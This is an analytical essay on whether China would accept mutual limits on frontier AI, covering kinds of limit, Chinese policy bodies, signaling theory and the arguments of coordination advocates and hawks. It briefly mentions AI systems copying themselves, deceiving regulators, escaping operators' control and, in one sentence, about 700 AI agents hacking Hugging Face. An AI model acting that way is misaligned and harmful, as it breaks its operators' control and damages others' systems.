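# Would China Accept Limits on Frontier AI? The Evidence and the Dispute

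## The question and how to weigh evidence on it

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence and compete over it. Some researchers, politicians and company heads fear that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause a catastrophe. It might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Many of these people want to slow development, but they disagree about whether Washington should seek limits that bind both countries ("mutual limits") or stay ahead of China. Much of that disagreement is about whether Beijing would accept such limits and keep to them.

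Some people think China would accept mutual limits if Washington made a serious offer. Others think Chinese talk about AI safety is strategic signaling. A third group sees Washington as the real obstacle. A fourth, mostly in China, sees American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China.

### Why people with the same fear disagree

Whether China would accept limits on frontier AI is a crux, a factual question whose answer would change what someone advocates. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, Chinese companies will still build the dangerous systems later, and the United States will have given up its lead for that delay. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that American companies know they cannot slow down alone, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as theirs.

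The point became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, set off a debate about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he argued, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

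A person can be very frightened of AI and still want to race. Anthropic argues, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in developing the technology. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" in November, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The same article quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay by someone who came to share Amodei's worries, argues that he overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to the other and both end up arming.

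People usually called hawks hold that the United States should stay ahead because China cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Coordination advocates want the major powers to agree on limits. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* gives their basic argument, which is that each country may refuse to regulate alone for fear of handing the other an advantage, and a treaty would remove that fear. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary for LawAI, compare the situation to a footrace with a great prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. A runner who leads by nine and a half miles should keep running, but two runners still at the starting line would do better to call the race off, if each can count on the other to stop.

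There is a reasonable argument that Beijing's consent matters less than this discussion suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likens Chinese labs to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American labs have already tested. It estimates that Chinese models trail by six or seven months and would trail by thirteen or fourteen without this help. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too, and Washington could regulate for a while without an agreement. The estimate is rough because it relies on how capabilities have scaled with computing power in the past, but the mechanism is plausible. It works best for short delays, since a lead of some months would run out during a slowdown of years, and Chinese labs that had caught up would no longer be held back by the American pace.

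Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. China's willingness to accept limits would not change the position of someone who would race at any margin and whatever Beijing offered, even if it comes up in every argument.

### Four kinds of limit

"Would China accept limits?" has no single answer, because people use the word for at least four different things:

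1. Incident notification. Each government tells the other when an AI system has done something dangerous, such as breaking into computers outside its test environment. Development continues as before.
2. Limits on use. Both countries rule out certain applications and may go on improving the technology. The existing example is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons, which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, cite as a sign of progress.
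3. Limits on dangerous capabilities, or red lines. Neither country may allow a system that can do certain things. Scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a list that included autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human approval) and deceiving regulators.
4. Limits on pace or scale. These restrict how fast AI improves or how much computing power goes into it. One candidate, from Amodei's November proposal, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

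A government that agrees to incident notification accepts some embarrassment and gives up some secrecy. A limit on pace is a large concession for the country that is behind, which would give up the chance to catch up. How much a government gives up by accepting a red line depends on where negotiators draw it. A ban on something no lab can yet build would restrict little today, while a strict ban on recursive self-improvement would be close to a limit on pace.

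Evidence that China would accept incident notification is weak evidence that it would accept a slower pace, because even a government racing as fast as it can would want to be told when the other side's system escapes. Willingness to slow down would be better evidence of willingness to notify, since a government ready to slow its own industry would be unlikely to object to reporting accidents.

Chinese advisers distinguish between these limits. At a forum in Hong Kong, covered in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected a general slowdown, saying "Development is paramount", but accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market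 forces to set the pace, along with mandatory incident reporting. His support for reporting does not amount to support for slowing down.

### Who decides, and who is talking

Chinese statements about AI come from many people, few of whom could commit the country to anything. Sheehan maps the system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that parts of the map are informed speculation. Political power lies with the Communist Party. Its top leaders and central commissions give direction and approval, and the bodies beneath them write nearly all the rules.

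| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Main regulator; lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules. It doubles as the office of a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planner; apparently coordinates AI policy across ministries, a role Beijing has never announced. Leads the plan to spread AI through the economy |
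| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, much of the testing and certification |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is heading; houses the office of the Party's science and technology commission |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities |

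Sheehan observes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while those with power often have little experience of such talks or little desire for them. This affects how to weigh anything a foreigner hears. A diplomat's warm words about safety are some evidence of the foreign ministry's brief, but much weaker evidence of whether the planners, whose job is to get AI into every industry, would accept a slower pace. A limit that slowed AI would almost certainly need a decision from the Party leadership.

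A small group of well-connected experts outside the ministries brings ideas from international science into policymaking but does not make the decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet).

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. The US and Chinese governments held one round on AI in Geneva in 2024, and in 2026 they agreed on a new official channel, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Track 2 talks bring together people outside government, such as the scientists who proposed the red lines in Beijing. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders. A Track 2 statement doesn't commit either government, however eminent its signatories, but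 it can bring an idea to people who advise one. Track 1 talks could lead to commitments, but officials there speak from instructions, so their statements are weaker evidence of what anyone privately believes.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which causes translation problems throughout this subject. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) proposes giving engineers two separate words, one for a system harming its surroundings (safety) and one for threats in the surroundings harming the system (security). When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers could see the change of emphasis, but the usual Chinese term covers both names.

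Zhao's concern is engineering, but in politics anquan also covers the security of the Party's rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 and found 31 main risks for AI developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that an earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dealt mainly with content the Party finds objectionable. A Chinese company that promises anquan may mean that it will test for dangerous capabilities or that its chatbot will give the approved answer about Taiwan.

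Anquan does not always mean censorship. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project pointed to a major Party decision that called for an AI anquan supervision system in a passage on public safety, not on content. Sheehan notes that two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration have since published a risk framework that gives considerable space to loss of human control. The specific danger a document names, such as "loss of control" or "biological weapons", is a better guide to its meaning than the word anquan because it is much harder to misread.

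### Cheap talk and costly signals

If a Chinese official plainly names the right danger and calls it grave, how much that should change anyone's mind depends on whether the statement is cheap talk or a costly signal. Cheap talk is a statement that sincere and insincere speakers alike would make, because they give up nothing by making it. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would be unlikely to take, because it requires giving up something of value. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies the idea to AI and defines costly signals by the political, reputational or monetary loss the sender would suffer for backing down.

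CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A government can tie its hands by making a public commitment before an audience that would punish a retreat. It can sink costs at the start, such as by building test facilities or requiring companies to register their algorithms. It can take on installment costs, which fall due over time, such as continuing verification or an accounting of the AI chips in its data centers. Or it can take on reducible costs, which later conduct may offset, such as investment in interpretable AI models. Installment costs would be the strongest evidence that a government would accept a limit on pace, because such a limit would require something close to verification and chip accounting.

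An example with invented numbers shows the difference in weight. An observer starts with a probability of 0.4 that Beijing is willing to accept a particular limit. In a group of 1,000 governments in Beijing's position, that would mean 400 are willing to accept it and 600 are not.

Now suppose the government declares that it takes AI risk very seriously, and that 95% of willing governments would say this, as would 85% of unwilling ones. Of 400 willing and 600 unwilling governments, 380 and 510 would make the declaration. The probability that a government making it is willing is therefore 380 / (380 + 510), or about 0.43. The declaration raises the observer's estimate by about three percentage points, from 40% to 43%.

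Suppose instead that the government does something expensive, which 30% of willing governments would do and only 3% of unwilling ones. Then 120 willing governments and 18 unwilling ones act. The probability that the government is willing becomes 120 / (120 + 18), or about 0.87.

How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is about 1.1 for the declaration and 10 for the act. Inaction is weaker evidence than hawks sometimes suppose. Since 70% of willing governments would not have acted either, seeing no act lowers the estimate only from 0.4 to about 0.32. The other side can err by overcounting repeated declarations. Ten declarations, treated as independent evidence, would raise the estimate to about 0.67, but a government that has settled on a talking point repeats it, so the tenth declaration adds almost nothing to the first.

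Expense alone does not make an act informative, either. China's system for registering and testing AI models is costly to run, and CSET lists registration as an example of a sunk cost. But according to Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration built the system mainly to protect existing controls on online content. A government with no interest in mutual limits would have built it too. As evidence of willingness to slow down, the system is much closer in strength to the declaration than to the act.

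Talk can still carry some information, depending on who hears it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, which makes them hard to explain as a performance for foreigners. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly left international declarations out of their comparison of American and Chinese documents because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that American officials cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that Beijing treats a risk "very seriously", but that over a sustained dialogue it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This is evidence of competence and attention but not a promise to act, and Sheehan thinks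 binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now.

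## The case that China would accept mutual limits

People who think Beijing would accept limits on AI expect different things from it. Some expect useful talks. Others expect China to hold back in its own interest, with or without an agreement, and a few have drafted a treaty under which both countries would stop building more capable systems. These claims need different evidence, so it matters who makes each one.

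### What the advocates claim

Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is an interview with Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organization in Beijing. Ng concluded that international coordination is "more feasible than many may think", citing China's rules on generative AI, its growing technical research on safety and the worries of its leading scientists. She said the government acts partly from "genuine concern about AI safety", which she thinks outsiders overlook, as well as from an interest in social stability and economic growth. She did not claim that everyone in China shares this concern, and said Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones in governing their own frontier risks.

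China already requires companies to register certain algorithms and assess their security, and Tse said in that interview that regulators could easily add a danger such as help with chemical weapons to those checks. This is a good reason to think Beijing could enforce a limit at home, but not to think it would agree to one. Tse's Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues against the idea that America can ignore safety because China ignores it. On *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed cooperation on shared red lines, risk management frameworks and emergency protocols. Only the red lines would directly restrict what a company may build.

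Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports talks with China but also wants the United States to stay ahead. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told a House committee that winning the race to powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient", because the country also had to get safety right. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), he said the United States should keep its lead, partly by restricting chip exports. He also said that rivals could talk about AI, recalling that Washington and Moscow had found ways to talk about nuclear weapons during the Cold War and adding, "The same can be done here."

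Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, expects China and the United States each to restrict AI out of self-interest. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. His essay *The Hopium Wars* opposes the "entente" strategy, in which democracies scale up AI quickly and block their rivals' access to chips. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, until they could show quantitatively that they can control it. In the comments below the essay, Tegmark called it "flawed" to think that either country would abstain only because of an agreement. He expects the two to negotiate after they have acted on their own, to harmonize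 their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asks for much more. Its staff think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty sets out these terms:

- Neither country may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). By 2025 about thirty models had used more than ten times that amount.
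- Training runs above 10²² operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Owners must move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.
- A council, consisting at first of the two countries, governs by unanimous consent.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI imagines Washington and Beijing first jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warning each other of major training runs, and only later negotiating limits on training.

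MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists eleven signals, most of them speeches, declarations and warnings from scientists, as evidence that China has been willing to "engage on global AI governance" since at least 2017. Only one, Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, shows the Chinese government accepting a specific limit. The list is much stronger evidence that Beijing will talk than that it would accept the treaty MIRI proposes.

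Other advocates of cooperation avoid promising a binding deal. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country advances its own safety work without waiting for a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls for common ground on AI that helps people acquire biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at a Beijing university, calls AI safety one of the few areas where "constructive engagement is still possible".

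The more ambitious claims need an argument about why China would give something up. It has four steps, which different advocates supply:

1. The Communist Party prizes control, so it would not want an AI system that it cannot control.
2. A race to build uncontrollable AI has no winner, so China has nothing to gain by staying in it.
3. China is behind, so it would gain from a pause.
4. Rivals have cooperated before when their survival was at stake.

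### The Party's wish for control

According to Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple*, Elon Musk said he made this argument to senior leaders on a visit to China, warning them that a superintelligence could unseat the Party. "I think that did resonate," he said. Musk's impression is the only evidence that it did, but the premise is plausible, because a party that polices what chatbots say about Taiwan is unlikely to welcome a system that ignores its instructions.

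A government can fear an outcome and still do little about it if it thinks the outcome is unlikely or far away. Chan thinks this describes China. Its AI companies have limited computing power and see slower progress, so they believe rapidly self-improving AI is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. He asks why policymakers would accept a slowdown when they don't think a crisis is imminent.

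Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, said in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that she "would not count on China" to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what AGI may do within China.

The internet is a worrying precedent for the advocates because it suggests that Chinese officials would first try to build AI and regulate its use. The precedent is imperfect because the Party could let the internet grow and add censorship as problems appeared, whereas there might be no later chance to add controls if an AI system escaped its operators.

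The Party's wish for control is therefore a better argument that China would accept a narrow red line than that it would accept a slower pace of AI development. Gao Wen, the government adviser who spoke at the Hong Kong forum, made much the same distinction.

Even a leadership that wanted a broad treaty might have trouble carrying it out. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a good chance one proposal, *A Narrow Path*, would struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The writer nonetheless thinks the future may depend on such treaties.

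### A race without a winner

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one wins. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right about that, racing to build it would be as self-defeating for Beijing as for Washington.

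But a government that thinks it could keep control of a superintelligence has a reason to want one. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, acknowledged that wielding a superintelligence would bring enormous power, and said he could imagine this being "very attractive to states".

The discussion under Tegmark's essay shows why people who agree about much else part ways here. One commenter argued that the real crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Another replied that the two are connected:

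P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

People who agree that a controlled superintelligence would probably entrench a dictatorship can still fear different things, because they may disagree about whether anyone would control it. Tegmark thinks control is unlikely, so for him it makes little difference who wins the race. Chinese and American officials alike have a strong reason to care who wins if they think the winner would probably be in control.

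Tegmark's comparison with drugs and aircraft also has a gap. Drug standards protect a country's patients whatever its neighbors do, but refusing to build uncontrollable AI doesn't protect a country if a rival builds it. The country would therefore want some assurance about the rival first. MIRI's account of the race as a coordination problem that requires a verified agreement is more convincing on this point than Tegmark's.

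### What the trailing side would gain

A pause could spare China a race it would otherwise lose. American companies have more computing power, and if their AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the gap could widen quickly. But this is a reason to accept a pause only if Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind. If they expect to catch up, they would see a pause as keeping China in second place. Chan reports that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap.

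The trailing side would be best off if only the leader stopped. A Chinese official could sincerely welcome an American slowdown without intending to join it, so praise for American restraint would be poor evidence that China would accept mutual limits. China's willingness would also depend on how a limit was designed. A fixed ceiling above China's present level would let it catch up first, and Beijing would presumably find that easier to accept than an equal slowdown.

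Clark and Amodei, however, would keep the chip controls in place while asking China to cooperate. When Amodei published his call for pacing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). For Beijing, a pause on those terms offers little of the gain this step of the argument assumes.

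### Enemies who cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. Siddiqui and colleagues cite this as proof that rivals can work together on matters central to their rivalry. Clark gives the example of arms control talks. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, compares rules for data centers with the START treaties, under which each side could check that the other was decommissioning weapons.

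These precedents support different kinds of limit. Work on preventing accidental detonations made weapons safer without reducing their number, so it is a good precedent for incident notification or sharing safety techniques, but offers very little support for slowing AI development. The START treaties cut arsenals, which makes them a closer precedent for a limit on scale. But MIRI draws its inspection rules from agreements made in 1987 and 1991, about four decades into the nuclear race, when each side could already destroy the other. People who fear that AI will soon escape control expect to have less time than that to reach an agreement.

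Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points to further differences between AI and nuclear arms control. A nuclear power station is fairly easy to distinguish from a bomb, and international inspectors have long experience of doing so, whereas the same AI model may advance science and help someone kill. AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from the systems themselves, while arms control dealt chiefly with threats between states. This last difference may help the advocates of mutual limits, since a system that escapes its operators' control could threaten both governments.

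MIRI puts the most emphasis on that common threat. *The Coalition* (2025), its response to people who ask why rivals would join its treaty, compares the treaty to wartime alliances. It cites Britain and the United States, which fought beside the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Second United Front, in which the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

These allies all faced an enemy with an army, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast, and the countries asked to unite against it are the ones building it. MIRI acknowledges that one could object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer with time. It imagines a world where either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The wartime cases make it believable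 that China would cooperate under those conditions, but they aren't evidence that the conditions will arise.

### Shared concerns on paper

Cooperation may depend on whether China and the United States see the same dangers in AI. To find out how far they do, Siddiqui and colleagues collected and compared 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The government documents came from a policy database and from Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China. They also included company white papers and papers describing new models, since companies influence policy and show how they apply the rules. They kept to national-level documents from 2023 or later, except for some older Chinese texts and two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

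Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly differed in understanding or emphasis.

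| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems failing in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
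| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The Chinese and American documents overlap strongly on matters that would trouble any maker of commercial software. Their overlap is rated moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category that covers the dangers that worry coordination advocates, and the details are less encouraging. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, but removed the reference from a later draft. A state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed it as a content problem alongside gambling and pornography. The Chinese documents show some concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but the American documents discuss these dangers much more.

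Overlap was weak on "controls on inputs", the entry in the table most relevant to a limit on pace. This entry covers restrictions on data and computing power, which a government would probably need to slow frontier AI.

This kind of comparison can show that two governments share enough vocabulary to begin a conversation, which was its only purpose here, but not how much either would give up. A ministry may list a risk because it plans to act on it, or because a foreign document listed it first. One of the two sources for the government documents was a report about AI safety, so the sample is a poor guide to how prominent the subject is in Chinese policy as a whole.

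The American half is also out of date. It relies heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which the government has since rescinded, so some of the reported overlap is with a policy that Washington no longer follows. One analyst took a safety pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between AI developers in the two countries. Discussing that pledge, a writer for the China Media Project welcomes the search for common ground but warns more generally that it can hide how differently the Party sees AI.

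### What would prove the advocates wrong

A commenter named Akash asked Tegmark what would make him stop believing in cooperation and support the race. Akash's own tentative answer was strong evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had considerably worse safety plans than the Americans. If such evidence existed, he saw only two options, which were to reach AGI first or to hope that China changed its mind. He didn't think anyone had such evidence.

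In his reply, Tegmark named no evidence that would change his view. He wrote that self-interest had not yet produced restraint because leaders in both countries still did not understand the payoffs. This makes his position hard to refute, since restraint would confirm it and he could explain continued racing by saying that leaders still did not understand. MIRI can similarly explain a Chinese refusal by saying that the threat was not yet clear enough. Tegmark also believes that China's leaders seem more worried about extinction than Western leaders do, but another commenter called the evidence for this reasonably weak.

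Both arguments would be seriously in doubt if Chinese leaders came to see loss of control as likely and near, and sped up AI development anyway. Short of that, the best test would be a specific American offer that bound both countries equally, let each verify the other's compliance and did not aim to keep China behind. If China refused such an offer, that would be strong evidence against the advocates. Beijing's angry reply to Amodei is much weaker evidence, because he runs a company and wanted to keep the chip controls.

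Ng's more modest claim is easier to check. The two governments have since agreed to official talks on AI, as she would have expected. If they can't agree in those talks even to notify each other of incidents, which would require China to give up little, her judgment that coordination is feasible will look much too hopeful.

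## The case that Chinese safety talk is strategic signaling

Few hawks claim that China's leaders are indifferent to dangerous AI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concedes in the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but he calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution. Some hawks fear AI as much as coordination advocates do. "You cannot do safety from second place," Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, said in September 2026.

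Hawks suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get something else, but they disagree about what. They make five charges, and the evidence for one often doesn't support another.

| Beijing's supposed aim | What Beijing would do if the charge were true | What a sincerely worried government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the leader | Welcome American restraint and avoid limits on its own labs | Want limits on its own labs too |
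| Loosen chip controls | Lose interest in safety once chips are off the agenda | Keep working on safety whatever happens to chips |
| Win influence over global rules | Back its own texts and refuse equally good ones from others | Sign a sound text from any sponsor |
| Protect the regime | Put its effort into what chatbots say | Also test what AI systems can do |
| Gain information and prestige without restraint | Agree to meetings and declarations but avoid duties | Disclose its own accidents and accept duties |

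If any of the four charges other than regime protection were true, Beijing would also talk about safety mainly to foreigners. Warnings in internal Party texts therefore count against those four charges.

### Slowing the leader

Bill Drexel, then at CNAS and now at the Hudson Institute, made an early version of this charge when China attended Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. He discussed a paper on AI risk that he thought Chinese officials might have approved (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He said their approval could mean that they were worried, or that joining the discussion at least gave China time to work on its own AI. He added that China's leaders might push for strict international rules to hinder the Americans if export controls convinced them that they could not keep pace.

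The Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* goes much further, claiming that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Senator Bernie Sanders. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* mentions that Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to discuss AI safety, but he did so publicly, and an invitation is not evidence that Beijing directs him. His bill to ban superintelligence drew on advice from ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI.

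Beijing's conduct mostly counts against this charge. When Americans began debating a slowdown in September 2026, a government that wanted American labs to slow down had good reason to encourage the debate. China's foreign ministry instead complained of "fearmongering". Amodei's wish to keep the chip controls may explain some of the anger, but Beijing could have praised the idea of a slowdown and objected only to the controls.

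Beijing was also slow to discuss safety when Washington first asked. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese gave the idea a "cold shoulder" before deciding that it had little downside.

The evidence fits Drexel's conditional version better. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. But a wave of accidents occurred in the same period, including the July attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fear of such accidents would explain China's greater willingness to talk just as well.

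### Loosening chip controls

Chris McGuire makes this charge most fully in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that Beijing's first concern is falling further behind. He estimates that China trails by about eight months. Beijing thinks it can close the gap, he argues, but Chinese companies and leaders call American chip controls their biggest constraint. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

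The House Select Committee on China shares the premise. At a hearing in April, its chairman, John Moolenaar, said China depends on American technology and will "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot" (Quaggin 2026). The committee's *The US Must Win the AI Race* describes a "new Cold War" with AI at its center.

Safety promises could plausibly help China get chips. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risks would address many of Washington's stated reasons for its restrictions. The article presents this as a hopeful path, but hawks distrust the incentive it describes.

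McGuire's main evidence is the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) corroborates the complaints, reporting that Beijing itself announced its objection to American "restrictions and pressure". Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) supports new talks but agrees that the Chinese delegation wanted the export controls lifted.

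McGuire's description of the delegation is less accurate. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, as well as diplomats. An official from a science ministry may still know little about testing models, and people familiar with the meeting told Geopolitechs that the delegation leaned heavily toward diplomats and general policy officials.

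Complaints about chips are weak evidence of insincerity, because a government that sincerely feared AI would also resent export controls. Beijing's conduct when it has no chips to gain is better evidence. Gewirtz observes that Chinese regulators, worried about giving foreigners leverage, have forbidden labs to buy Nvidia chips the labs want. This is hard to reconcile with a safety policy aimed mainly at getting those chips, although Beijing might still want the equipment to make its own.

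In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose talks that exclude export controls, a condition McGuire also wants. If Beijing took part seriously in such talks, the charge of strategic signaling would be much weaker.

### Writing the world's rules

Beijing barely hides its wish for influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should "vigorously engage in international cooperation on AI" and help developing countries build their capabilities. He was addressing the Party's own leaders, so his remarks are hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

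Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a diplomatic campaign with the same aim. They count three major Chinese proposals on AI governance between 2023 and 2025, and argue that Beijing has gained influence in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warn that China is exporting its model of AI governance and could define the future of speech.

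China's choice of forums partly fits the claim that its safety talk is strategic. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing promotes its ideas through the United Nations and blocs of developing countries, but refused to sign agreements at other meetings, such as the AI safety summit in Seoul. However, Beijing may have refused because it disliked an agreement's contents rather than its sponsor.

The talks with Washington fit this charge less well. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts think a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. If Beijing cared only about speaking for them, it would have had good reason to avoid such talks.

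### Safety as regime security

In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued that Western readers mistake anquan for their own idea of safety, when the Party's first priority is political control. He was answering Clark, Sheehan and Singer. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Sheehan thought official uses of the term had begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Singer had found a consensus in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024.

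Colville compares that pledge with the standards the Cyberspace Administration issued three months later. The pledge mentions red-teaming, which means questioning a model to find unsafe answers. To a Western researcher, this suggests testing for dangerous abilities. The standards put political violations first on their list of risks and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which companies must update at least monthly.

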